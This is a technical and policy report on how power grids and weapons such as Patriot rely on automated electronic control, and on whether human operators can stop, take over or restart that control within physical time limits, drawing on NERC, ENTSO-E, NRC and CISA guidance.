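# Automated Electronic Control of Power Grids and Weapons, and Whether People Can Still Override It

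## What stands between a person and the machine

Power grids and modern weapons both run on electronic control. Sensors measure the current in a line or the path of an aircraft, computers calculate a response, and coils, motors or launchers carry it out. Usually a person at a screen still gives the orders or watches the equipment act on its own. A manual override is anything that lets that person stop, replace or restart an automated function, from a cancel button on the screen to a hand crank on a machine many kilometres away.

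Operational technology, or OT, is the engineering term for the computers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes building and transport systems as well as industrial ones, because commands in all of them have physical effects. OT does not have to involve artificial intelligence. Much of the automation in grids and weapons follows fixed rules, some of which are half a century old.

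### Opening a circuit breaker from a control room

A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt the heavy current in a power line or transformer. It is located in a substation, often one where nobody works. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, describes the substations that connect wind and solar farms to the Polish grid as typically unmanned.

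The control-room operator sees and switches this equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Another layer of software, the energy management system (EMS), uses SCADA's measurements to keep generation in balance with demand and to calculate whether the grid would survive the loss of one more line or generator. The EMS helps the operator decide whether to open a breaker, and the operator then opens it through SCADA.

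Ahmad's *Supervisory Control* (2026) describes the steps in sending a command to a breaker. The operator selects the breaker's symbol on the screen. The software checks that this user has the authority to switch it, that nobody is operating the same breaker from another console, and that no maintenance block applies. A window then opens for the operator to confirm the command. Up to this point, the operator can override the command simply by closing the window.

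After confirmation, the SCADA server sends the command over a communications link to the substation, where a remote terminal unit (RTU) receives it and carries it out. The RTU also sends measurements to the control room. In some plants, a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs a machine or process, does the RTU's job. In older wiring, the RTU energises an auxiliary relay, whose contacts switch the breaker's control circuit. In newer stations, the RTU sends a digital message to an intelligent relay, which can run its own safety checks before acting.

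The control-room operator can do little about a command on this stretch except send the opposite one afterwards, but someone in the substation can do more. *Substation Circuit Breaker SCADA Cut-Over* (Stokes, 2018) describes how linemen moved one breaker to a new RTU. They first opened and locked the small switches that fed direct current to the old RTU and to the breaker's control circuit. With those open, no electrical command or fault signal could move the breaker. Because the breaker can't trip on a fault in that state, the method suits one that is already out of service, as this one was.

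In the last step, a contact closes and current from the station's batteries flows through the trip coil, a solenoid that releases a latch so that a spring can throw the breaker open. According to a guide to trip circuits from Electrical Engineering Portal, this final circuit stays hard-wired even in substations that otherwise communicate digitally. The breaker's new position then travels back up the chain as a two-digit code. In Ahmad's account, 01 means closed and 10 means open, while 00 and 11 both indicate to the operator that something is wrong.

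Often no person gives the command. When a protective relay detects a fault, such as a short circuit, it energises the trip coil itself, in less time than an operator would need to read the alarm.

If everything upstream fails, workers can fall back on local control, which means operating the equipment by hand at the site, without the remote control network. TestGuy's *Circuit Breaker Control Schematic Explained* shows that the control switch on a breaker's cabinet door works through the electrical control circuit, so a flat station battery disables it. The button on the face of a typical medium-voltage breaker instead releases the spring mechanically, and a worker can also charge the closing spring by hand, according to Electrical Engineering Portal's *CB Control Schematics*. A Siemens breaker manual shows a hand crank for charging the spring, and ABB lists manual charging, closing and tripping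 among the features of one of its outdoor breakers. These are forms of mechanical reversion, which relies on a direct physical linkage (a cable, rod, hydraulic valve or hand crank) that works when the electronics are dead.

Some blocks on human action are useful safeguards. The breaker that Stokes describes needs gas at a set pressure to work properly. If the pressure drops far enough, the RTU locks the breaker and uses other devices to isolate it. Overriding that lock by hand would be a bad idea, because the breaker might no longer interrupt the current.

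Solar panels, batteries and modern wind turbines, which engineers call inverter-based resources, connect to the grid through power electronics whose behaviour depends on software. A worker can disconnect such a plant by opening its breaker but can't do the inverter's job by hand. The plant can keep running without remote control, though. CERT Polska found that when attackers damaged RTUs at Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025, grid operators lost remote control of the sites but the farms kept generating.

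### Firing an air-defence missile

The US Army's Patriot system, in service since 1984, defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Each unit has a radar, launchers and a control station where the crew sits. Much of what outsiders know about how people and automation share the work comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the system.

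The chain begins when the radar detects an object and the computer builds a track, a running record of its position and movement. Software then classifies the track, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student case study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists the ways the crew can check this classification: an electronic challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, the object's flight history, and reports from other sensors such as radar aircraft. The crew cannot see the target itself, so their only defence against a false track is to doubt the screen and look for information that contradicts it.

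According to the US Army field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the software then works out which tracks are hostile and threatening and in what order to engage them. It shows the operators the result, with friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. Bertuccelli writes that a tactical control officer decides whether to engage and an assistant fires the missile, and that the engage button and an override are directly in front of the operator. The computer sends the launcher the launch command and the data for the missile's first turn. The crew can still abort the missile in flight.

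The crew's control over a launch depends on a mode setting, which determines what happens if they do nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the missile launches only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it launches unless an operator halts the engagement. These arrangements are usually called human in the loop and human on the loop, respectively. The crew, screen and buttons are the same in both modes.

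According to the field manual, the operator can override any automatic engagement decision, but Hawley is much less comfortable with the crew's degree of control. The automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which a crew can influence the engagement logic. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that this logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many other things it could hit by mistake. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* defines effective control of Patriot as the operators, rather than the automated system, making the final decision to shoot or hold fire. A crew that can veto an engagement but has no good basis for deciding when to do so does not obviously meet that definition.

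During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. As a side effect, an order to make the launchers ready became, in practice, an order to fire.

This chain has no mechanical override like the button on the face of a breaker. The console override, the standby setting and the abort command all act through electronics, and nobody can steer an interceptor by hand. Some other weapons still have mechanical controls. A gun turret may have a hand crank, and in older aircraft cables or rods connect the pilot's stick to the control surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends signals to a computer, which moves the surfaces, and the pilot can revert to mechanical control only if the designers kept a mechanical linkage as well.

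### Stop, take over, restart

An override may have to do any of three jobs, and a device that does one well can be useless for the others.

To stop is to halt the automation. A Patriot operator who cancels an automatic engagement has done it with a single action.

Taking over from the automation means doing its work by hand, which requires staff. In 2016, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and its partners began studying how eight volunteer utilities would restore the grid after a blackout if SCADA or the EMS had also failed. The utilities said they would send field crews to substations to operate the equipment and report readings to the control room by voice.

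Restarting means bringing the system back after a collapse. On a grid, this begins with a black start, in which operators re-energize the network from generators that can start without outside power. The utilities told FERC that they could start those generators, and the next ones in line, without SCADA or the EMS, though the whole restoration would take longer and need more staff.

Stopping an automated system usually has drawbacks. A missile battery that cannot fire protects nobody, and a utility that shuts off a control network still has to supply power. The clearest case is isolation, which means deliberately cutting operational technology (OT) off from all other networks while service continues, usually to keep an attacker out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance with partner agencies in other countries, distinguishes an isolated network, which can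 be disconnected and still do its job, from a separate one, which shares no equipment with other networks. After isolation, a person will most likely have to complete any automated process that used to cross the boundary, as the directorate's earlier *CI Fortify* (2025) had warned operators.

### What makes an override adequate

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) deals with workers who must operate equipment by hand, outside the main control room, while part of a nuclear plant is on fire. Its distinction between feasible and reliable actions is useful well beyond nuclear plants. An action is feasible if a worker can complete it in the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high success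 rate.

The NRC's criteria carry over to grids and weapons fairly well, once authority and endurance join the list. An override is adequate if it passes these tests:

- The person can tell that something is wrong. A frozen display defeats this one. Utilities described to FERC how control-room screens can stay visible with no working SCADA behind them.
- The person has time. The clock runs from the first sign of trouble to the moment of harm. Diagnosis time + time to carry out the action + a safety margin must come to no more than that. The second item includes fetching tools, getting there and checking that the action worked, and the NRC wants the margin for things like locked doors and stiff handwheels.
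- The override has a path that does not share the failed part. When one fault disables both the main system and its backup, engineers speak of a common-mode failure. Crews who stand in for SCADA depend on phones and radios, and whatever broke the data links may have broken those too.
- The people have the skill, the numbers and the authority. NRC reviewers do not count a plant's fire brigade among the staff available to work the valves. On skill, Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Authority is a separate matter: since 2003 the US Air Force has had the final word on any Patriot shot, so an Army crew can have the means to fire without the permission.
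- They can keep it up as long as needed. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators of vital services to be able to run in isolation for three months. For a missile crew the strain is different, hours of watching a screen on which nothing happens, and Hawley considers people very poor at it.

Evidence on whether real overrides work comes in several forms. Engineering analysis can prove that a person is too slow for a task, but not that a person with enough time will succeed. Laws and standards set out what operators must have, and surveys and audits check whether they have it, though many of these rely on self-reporting. FERC chose its eight utilities partly for their reputation for competence, so their answers probably make the industry look better than it is. Reports of accidents and attacks show overrides under real conditions, but each covers a single case, and in most of them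 something went badly wrong. Exercises and experiments test people directly, but under milder conditions than a real emergency. The NRC cautions that a drill is unlikely to include real smoke, and that workers in a running plant may only be able to pretend to turn a valve.

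## Where people are too slow: the engineering analysis

Physics limits the response time for some functions in grids and weapons so tightly that even the best-trained crew couldn't perform them by hand. People need about a fifth of a second to react to a signal they expect, and at least several seconds to make sense of an alarm they don't expect.

### Time scales on a grid

Operators in a transmission control room work on a scale of minutes. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes how American operators still carry out most control actions themselves, talking them through with other control rooms and field crews, who may have to drive out and turn a crank.

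Grid automation is much faster than the people supervising it. Most of the figures come from *Best Protection Practices for HV and EHV AC-Transmission Systems* (2018), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, and *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and Bulk Power System Reliability Needs* (2020), published by NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America. Automatic generation control, software that adjusts the output of power plants to bring the grid's frequency back to normal, works over minutes, which puts it between the fastest automation and human operators. NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances* describes a disturbance in July 2024 after which the frequency took about four minutes to settle.

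| What happens | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A battery's inverter responds to a change in frequency | under one cycle (1/60 s) | NERC |
| A relay and breaker clear a short circuit | under 0.1 s with modern equipment | ENTSO-E |
| Backup protection clears it if the breaker sticks | within 0.3 s at the highest voltages | ENTSO-E |
| Relays disconnect industrial customers who have agreed to it | 0.25 to 0.5 s | NERC |
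| Turbines raise their output | over several seconds | NERC |
| Automatic load shedding begins | about 10 s after a large loss in Texas, on a rough estimate | NERC |
| Frequency returns to normal | about 4 min in the 2024 disturbance | NS Energy |
| Operators correct the most dangerous overloads | up to 15 min | Anderson and colleagues |
| Operators recheck whether the grid is secure | every 5 min in practice, every 30 min by rule | Anderson and colleagues |

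The generators set the time limit for clearing a short circuit. A nearby fault lowers the voltage, so a generator can deliver little of its power while the turbine keeps pushing the shaft. The rotor speeds up and its angle moves ahead of the rest of the grid. Once the breaker opens, the generator can deliver more power than the turbine supplies, and the rotor slows. Under the rule in ENTSO-E's *Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017), the generator stays in step only if the braking after the fault can absorb the energy the rotor gained during it. The critical limit is usually less than 150 milliseconds, according to ENTSO-E's protection guide.

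A rough calculation shows why half a second is too slow. Suppose a fault blocks all the power from a 50 Hz generator running at full output, with enough energy in its rotor to supply that output for four seconds. After t seconds, the rotor angle has grown by ½ · (2π · 50) / (2 · 4) · t² radians, which is about 25 degrees after 0.15 s and about 280 degrees after 0.5 s. Even if an operator spotted the fault instantly and pressed the right button half a second later, the generator would already have lost synchronism when the breaker opened.

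People control the relays in advance, by choosing their settings. According to ENTSO-E, specialists outside the control room usually run the stability studies, and control rooms generally don't simulate the motion of generators. The grid operators who answered ENTSO-E's questionnaire said the calculation is accurate to within 5 to 10 milliseconds.

People are too slow to take over from a protective relay. A worker can still stop it by opening its control circuit, as the linemen in Stokes's account did, and an operator can close the breaker again once the fault has gone.

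### How fast the frequency falls

When a large power station fails, the missing energy comes at first out of the spinning rotors of the remaining generators. They slow down, and because the grid's frequency is tied to their speed, it drops. The rate depends on four quantities:

- ΔP is the power that has gone missing, in gigawatts.
- f₀ is the normal frequency, 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America.
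- S is the combined rating of the spinning machines still connected, in gigawatts (strictly, gigavolt-amperes).
- H is the inertia constant, in seconds: how long the rotors could supply that rated output from their stored energy alone.

The energy in the rotors is therefore H · S. Kinetic energy goes with the square of speed, so a 1% drop in frequency releases about 2% of it. If the frequency changes at a rate df/dt, the rotors give up energy at a rate of 2 · H · S · (df/dt) / f₀, and before anything else responds this has to equal the missing power. Rearranging gives the size of the fall:

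df/dt = ΔP · f₀ / (2 · H · S)

Suppose a 50 Hz grid with 30 GW of spinning machines and an inertia constant H of 4 s loses 1.5 GW of generation. The frequency falls at 1.5 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30), or about 0.31 Hz per second, and reaches 49 Hz in 3.2 s. If H is 2 s, it reaches 49 Hz in 1.6 s. In continental Europe, automatic load shedding begins at 49 Hz, when relays start to cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid.

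No operator could choose which customers to drop in that time, let alone select, check and confirm a SCADA command. The operator might not even have seen the problem. Control-room screens receive new measurements every few seconds, according to Anderson and colleagues, so the frequency could fall by the first hertz between two updates.

NERC uses the same formula, except that it also subtracts the energy stored in the generator that failed, which makes the calculated frequency fall slightly faster. It applies this to a real event in Texas, where the frequency dropped by 0.034 Hz in half a second. If the frequency kept falling at that rate, it would reach the load-shedding threshold of 59.3 Hz in 10.3 s. NERC calls this a crude approximation. Generators and loads respond as the frequency falls, which makes the estimate inaccurate for a grid with plenty of inertia but better for one with little,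 where most turbines don't have time to respond. The formula does not cover voltage, which can also go out of control within seconds, as it did in the 2025 Iberian blackout.

Operators also cut off customers by hand. When an overload threatens a whole region but the grid is still holding together, American operators have 15 minutes to fix it and may disconnect customers to do so. People are too slow to do this when the deadline is three seconds. Reconnecting customers afterwards is less urgent, so a person can do it.

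### Why the time is getting shorter

Solar panels and batteries have no rotor, and the electronics in a modern wind turbine separate its rotor from the grid's frequency. When these sources displace conventional generators, H · S shrinks and the same loss makes frequency fall faster. ENTSO-E's *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021) projects a steady decline in inertia from 2025 to 2040. A steep fall can also cause more generators to disconnect, which makes frequency fall faster still. NERC cites a British disturbance in August 2019 in which about 350 MW of small generators disconnected because their protection reacted to the rate of change of frequency.

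In Texas, even relays can have little time to spare. The relays for the industrial customers in the table take up to half a second to disconnect them once the frequency falls to 59.7 Hz. Studies by the Texas grid operator, which NERC reproduces, put the critical level of stored energy at 94 gigawatt-seconds. Below that level, the largest plausible loss would take the frequency from 59.7 Hz to the load-shedding threshold before those relays could disconnect the customers.

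None of this means that a grid full of inverters has to be less stable. NREL's *Inertia and the Power Grid*, a fact sheet from a US energy laboratory, points out that inertia mainly buys a few seconds for the slow mechanical controls of conventional power plants. If electronic controls respond in fractions of a second, NLR's *Understanding Inertia Without the Spin* argues, the grid needs less of it. A simulation in NERC's paper supports this, with conditions. It replaced 80% of the conventional generators with inverters that respond to frequency:

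- When the inverters waited a full second before responding, the frequency fall was much deeper than on the all-conventional grid.
- With a delay of half a second, the two grids did about equally well.
- With a delay of 10 milliseconds, the inverter grid did considerably better.

The inverters in the simulation had power in reserve. A solar farm already running at full output has none to add, and in 2020 NERC noted that no rule required plants to hold any back. Even if plants do hold power back, the grid that performs best is the one whose stability depends most on software. I see no reason to doubt the laboratory's argument about keeping the power on, but it doesn't show that an operator could do the job by hand.

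Loads are changing too. A traditional electric motor draws less power as the frequency drops, which helps a little. NERC's rule of thumb is that a 1% fall in frequency reduces a demand of 50,000 MW by about 500 MW. Motors that run through power electronics help less.

Data centres create a larger problem because they can disconnect from the grid all at once. In the July 2024 disturbance, a failed component on one transmission line caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Relays cleared each one in 42 to 66 milliseconds, as intended, but the voltage dips made nearby data centres switch to their own backup power, removing about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. The formula also applies to lost demand, which makes frequency rise instead of fall. Frequency peaked at only 60.047 Hz because the eastern US grid is so large. Operators then had time to bring the voltage back down by disconnecting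 some voltage-boosting equipment.

It happened again on 22 July 2026 in Northern Virginia, on a larger scale. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) puts the lost demand at roughly 3 GW and reports that existing control systems restored normal conditions, though more slowly than usual. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts it at 3.8 GW and reports that PJM, the regional grid operator, called the event the largest of its kind in PJM's history. On the 30 GW example grid with H at 4 s, losing 3.8 GW of demand would raise the frequency by 1 Hz in about 1.3 s.

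Computers that train AI models may add rapid swings in demand to these sudden losses. Ramlatchan (2026), in *FERC and the Office of Electric Reliability*, warns of AI loads that change by tens to hundreds of megawatts in milliseconds and could resonate with the grid's natural frequencies. The slide with this warning cites only web searches, so the numbers need better support, but no operator could react to a swing that fast.

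The data-centre events also expose a weakness in engineering analysis. According to NERC (2026), planning studies had not predicted the losses of this kind that it had analysed since 2022. The studies used sound equations for the grid but left out how the customers' own protection would behave, and engineers can't detect wrong inputs from the calculation alone. NERC (2026) also found from replies to an earlier alert that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for such loads.

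### Warning time against a sea-skimming missile

For a warship, the curvature of the Earth sets the deadline. An anti-ship missile that flies a few metres above the waves stays below the horizon of the ship's radar until it is quite close. Radar waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, and engineers usually allow for this by treating the Earth's radius R as a third larger than it is, or about 8,500 km. A radar at height h can then see the surface out to a distance of √(2Rh), and the height of the missile adds a similar term. With heights in metres and the distance d in kilometres:

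d ≈ 4.12 · (√h of the radar + √h of the missile)

A radar at a height of 20 m has a horizon of just under 28 km for a missile flying at 5 m. A missile at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 s. One at 900 m/s takes about 31 s.

The crew can use only part of this time to decide. Suppose that the radar needs 10 s to detect the missile and establish a reliable track, that the ship's interceptor averages 600 m/s, and that it must hit the missile at least 2 km away. These are illustrative round numbers, not the specifications of any real system. The crew then has about 72 s to decide against the slower missile and about 15 s against the faster one. If four fast missiles arrive together and one officer must approve each shot separately, the officer has less than 4 s for each.

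Allowing for a second shot after a miss leaves even less time to decide, because the first interceptor might have to meet the missile 8 km out. Against the slower missile, this leaves about 42 s for the decision. Against the faster one, the interceptor would have to launch about 8 s after the missile crossed the horizon, before the radar had finished establishing the track.

A taller mast adds little warning time because the distance to the horizon grows only with the square root of height. Doubling the radar's height to 40 m adds less than 9 s against the fast missile. A radar aircraft at 8,000 m could detect the same missile from almost 380 km away and give the ship about seven minutes, provided that it can distinguish the missile from the waves and its data link works. A navy can therefore give people more time to decide, as long as it can keep an aircraft in the air.

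Nobody can take over the guidance of an interceptor that closes on its target at 1,500 m/s. Whether a person can take over the decision to fire depends on the attack. The crew has time to approve each shot against one slow missile, but barely has time against one fast missile. Against several fast missiles, it has to make most of the decision beforehand, by choosing the operating mode, and keep a veto. Stopping takes only one action, so it remains possible if someone has a reason to do it in the few seconds available. Restarting a crashed combat system helps against the incoming missile only if it takes less than half a minute. A slower restart can help only against later attacks.

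### Aircraft that need a computer to stay in the air

In a conventional aircraft, when a gust lifts the nose, the forces on the wings and tail change and push it back down. Designers of many modern fighters give up some or all of this stability to gain agility and reduce drag. They place the centre of gravity behind the point where changes in lift effectively act. A gust that lifts the nose then creates a force that lifts it further, and the deviation grows exponentially.

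Whether a pilot can control an unstable aircraft depends on how long an error takes to double. The Wright brothers' 1903 Flyer was unstable in pitch, but they managed to fly it, with difficulty. If the error doubles every 0.15 s and a gust surprises the pilot, an error of 1 degree grows to about 10 degrees if the control surfaces take half a second to move. After one second without correction, it would reach about 100 degrees, although the aircraft would probably have broken up by then.

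Even constant attention isn't enough for a pilot to control this aircraft. The task is similar to balancing a stick on a fingertip, where a pencil is harder than a broom because it falls faster. In the standard mathematical model, someone who reacts to both the angle and its rate of change can keep the stick upright only if their total delay is less than about twice the doubling time. For this aircraft the limit is 0.3 s, which has to cover delays in the pilot's eyes, brain and hand as well as the hydraulics. A pilot whose total delay was right at the limit would have no margin for turbulence or for looking at anything else.

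A mechanical linkage between the stick and the control surfaces would not help here, because the pilot's corrections would still arrive too late. In such an aircraft the pilot chooses where to go and the computer keeps it flyable. The pilot cannot take over the computer's part, and stopping it means losing the aircraft. Designers therefore install several computers, so that one at a time can be restarted while the others keep flying the aircraft. The remaining danger is a common-mode failure, such as the same software error in all of them, which would leave the pilot no option but to eject.

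This argument applies only to strongly unstable aircraft. Many fly-by-wire airliners are stable enough for a pilot to control them with much simpler electronics.

### When stopping is unsafe

A stop button is most useful when the machine is harmless once stopped. If a factory robot freezes in place, its owner loses some production. In most of the cases above, stopping the automation removes a protection that people need at that moment. For instance, a blocked relay leaves a short circuit burning.

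The operator then has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the automation is wrong, b the harm if it is wrong and nobody stops it, and a the harm if it is right and somebody does. Stopping is the better choice when p · b is greater than (1 − p) · a, or equivalently when p is greater than a / (a + b). If stopping is harmless, any doubt justifies it. If a wrongful stop is nine times as bad as a wrongful action, the operator should be more than 90% sure that the automation is wrong before stopping it. A missile crew that sees the target only through the system's own screen will struggle to become that sure in 15 s.

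The data centres in Virginia show the same problem with an automatic stop. Each one disconnected from the grid to protect its computers, which was sensible for that building, but together they caused a larger disturbance than the fault they were responding to. Henry notes that they also have to reconnect gradually, because a sudden jump in demand would disturb the grid again.

Engineers can make an automatic system safer to switch off by installing another that can do the same job. ENTSO-E recommends two independent main protections for each of the highest-voltage lines, with separate battery supplies and trip coils, and with devices from different manufacturers or based on different operating principles. Technicians can then take one relay out of service for testing while the other keeps protecting the line.

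Calculations like these rest on assumptions about crews and equipment. The 72 s available against a slow missile depend on the radar performing to specification and the crew believing what it sees. Experiments are needed to show whether operators take over in the time they have, and only tests and real faults can show whether the second relay works when the first one is out.

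## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Rules exist partly to make companies and armed forces pay for backup relays, spare control rooms and trained crews. The strictest rules require a physical override, such as a switch that works without the main computer. More often they require a procedure, such as a written plan, a drill or a training course, and quite a few require only that someone use good judgment. These requirements are not evidence of what happens in practice, since a utility can have an approved restoration plan that its field crews have never read.

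### Losing the control room, restarting the grid

When Congress made grid reliability rules mandatory in 2005, it chose to have the industry help draft them rather than let FERC write them. Senator Murkowski recalled this decision at a 2017 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Efforts to Protect U.S. Energy Delivery Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2018). Once FERC approves a standard, NERC can enforce it under FERC's supervision, or FERC can enforce it directly. British Columbia uses the same standards, but its own utilities commission enforces them.

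NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality* (EOP-008) applies to organisations that operate transmission lines, balance supply with demand or oversee a whole region. Each must have a plan for losing its main control room, and the backup must be fully working within two hours. The plan must cover the tools operators use to see the grid, data links, voice communications, power supplies and security. Once a year, the organisation must time the changeover and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours.

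The backup is a second set of electronics with its own monitoring, control, logging and alarms. It protects well against a fire in the main control room, but less well against a software fault. The standard forbids the main and backup systems from depending on each other, but two control rooms can meet that rule while running identical programs, and a flaw in those programs could disable both. The standard does not require an organisation to show that it could run the grid with no control system at all. Nor does it require a third option when the main control room fails unexpectedly and the operators move to the backup.

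EOP-008 requires a procedure and duplicate equipment, but not manual controls. Auditors can check compliance largely from documents and can accept dated records as evidence of the annual test.

The companion standard, NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (EOP-005), requires every transmission operator to have a plan for restarting the grid, approved by its regional coordinator. The plan must name the black-start generators and the cranking paths, which are the lines that carry their power to the next power stations.

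Owners must test each black-start generator at least once every three calendar years to show that it can start without help from the grid. The generator should also energise a bus, the set of conductors where a station's lines meet. If that isn't possible during the test, the tester may instead confirm that it could, for instance by checking the relay that closes the breaker. The restoration plan needs verification only every five years, and a computer simulation is enough, so an operator can comply for years without anyone energising the full route from a black-start generator to the next generator it would help start.

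Control-room staff must train for restoration every year. Field workers whose part in the plan goes beyond their normal tasks need only two hours of training every two calendar years. Restoration could well depend on these workers if SCADA fails, since the utilities in FERC's study planned to send crews to the substations. Two hours is hardly enough to practise a night of switching by radio. The standard also doesn't require the plan to work without SCADA.

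### Nuclear plants, where the rules require a switch

Reactor rules are much more specific about manual control. US federal regulations incorporate IEEE 603, an engineering standard for reactor safety systems. It requires that control room operators be able to manually start each protective action that the automation starts, such as shutting down the reactor or turning on emergency cooling. The manual controls must involve as few separate steps and depend on as little equipment as possible. The operator physically turns a switch, but the override usually still needs an electrical circuit to carry the signal to the pump.

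Common-mode failure became a practical problem when nuclear plants began replacing analogue protection with software. A reactor may have four redundant safety channels that all run the same program, and the manual switch may send its signal through the same computers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a policy in 1993 on software faults that could disable a nuclear plant's protection system. Applicants must show that the plant would cope with each accident in its safety analysis even if such a fault disabled the system. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of performing that function that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. An operator can perform the function if there is enough time to diagnose the problem and act. The policy also called for displays and controls in the main control room that are independent of the safety computers.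 In 2023 the commission began to accept risk analysis as a justification for other designs.

Some rules require the backup to be another machine. Since 1984, US pressurised-water reactors have needed separate equipment that automatically starts the backup water supply to the steam generators and shuts down the turbine if the normal shutdown system fails. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews these designs before approving them and keeps inspectors at the plants.

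A nuclear applicant must consider what happens if the same error strikes every channel, while EOP-008 requires a grid operator to show only that neither control room relies on the other. Scale is probably part of the reason. A reactor has one main control room and one owner to question, while a large grid has thousands of substations with many owners. A grid operator can also usually manage without SCADA for a while, as long as nothing else goes wrong.

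### Running a grid cut off from other networks

In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its own version of CI Fortify, based on the Australian advice. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA told operators to assume that in a conflict the internet, telephone networks and suppliers would be unreliable and that attackers would already have some access to the OT network. It advised them to plan to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months", and to practise replacing damaged systems or changing to manual operation in case isolation fails.

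Manual operation is thus the fallback if the backup systems also fail. In *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), CISA and three other US government bodies had already urged operators to practise manual control and test their standby systems routinely.

The more detailed guide came in July. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* lists CISA as a co-publisher, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) led the work. It has six steps:

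1. Identify the vital systems, meaning the smallest set of equipment and networks that can deliver the essential service.
2. Identify the critical customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and set a target for what they need. For a grid this would be a number of megawatts at an acceptable quality. A utility can then plan to supply less than everyone.
3. Group equipment by how critical it is and how exposed it is to attack, so that each group can have its own protection.
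4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services, radio links and other utilities. For each one, record who owns it, what information it carries and how long the service can manage without it.
5. Build the points at which staff can disconnect the vital systems, and remove anything that would stop those systems working alone. A control system may, for example, get its clock time or check its passwords through a server on the corporate network.
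6. Write an isolation plan, agree in advance what will trigger each stage, keep a paper copy and test it.

The guide illustrates the last step with a fictional transmission company. The company first ends remote workers' access to OT, then remote access from its own offices. It next cuts the links between OT and other networks, then the less important links to other operators' OT, and finally isolates the vital systems completely. The directorate recommends testing all the systems together, because a test of one system can miss a dependency that appears only when the others are also cut off.

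Complete isolation is difficult for a grid because its equipment is spread over a large area. If substations can communicate only through a telephone company's network, the guide accepts strong encryption instead of physical isolation and tells operators to treat the company as hostile. Encryption keeps an intruder from reading or altering commands, but it doesn't help if the company's network stops working, so the operator also needs an emergency plan for an outage.

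Isolation also creates risks. Computers miss security updates, and staff have to carry data in on removable drives that may contain malicious software. The machine that scans those drives may have missed its updates too.

The guide covers stopping automated control better than it covers taking over by hand. It calls for physical points of disconnection, the closest thing network security has to a hard switch. It also requires operators to consider how to keep up the extra manual work for an extended period, but it sets no staffing levels and doesn't require hand controls at substations. In a commentary in POWER, Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense argues that utilities need to know which substations can run as separate islands and what staff would do by hand for each function that relies on SCADA, and that this takes engineering analysis and training.

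The required test is also short. EOP-008's annual test must last at least two hours, while the Australian directorate's target is three months. The two concern different problems, since a backup control room still has its computers, but the North American standard does not test whether staff could keep up manual work for weeks.

TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative* reports that CISA also tells operators to watch for guidance on when to isolate, both from CISA and from the agency responsible for their sector. That guidance may not reach them if, as assumed, communications are unreliable. The July guide partly addresses this problem with triggers agreed in advance, which let an operator isolate without waiting for a call.

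All of this is advice, and CISA's assessments are voluntary. The first began as a pilot in May, after layoffs and departures had weakened the regional offices that were to help carry them out. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, reports that the agency dropped six of its free assessments in September because of concerns about workload. The following month, its acting director said that a tabletop exercise programme for CI Fortify was nearly ready but gave no launch date, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*.

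### The "retro" law

The United States has also considered putting older technology back into the grid. Senators Angus King of Maine and Jim Risch of Idaho, who called this approach "retro", introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2017. After the 2015 cyberattack in Ukraine, operators had restored power fairly quickly by hand. The senators argued that since human-operated backups had helped there, American utilities should find out where such backups would help them.

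Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* describes the version of the bill the Senate passed in December 2018. The bill required the Department of Energy to run a two-year pilot programme through its national laboratories, with volunteers from utilities and manufacturers, to study analogue, non-digital and physical systems that could limit the damage from a cyberattack. It did not require any utility to install anything. It gave the pilot $10 million and a federal working group another $1.5 million.

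A companion bill had stalled in the House, so the sponsors tried again in the next Congress. The measure became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act.

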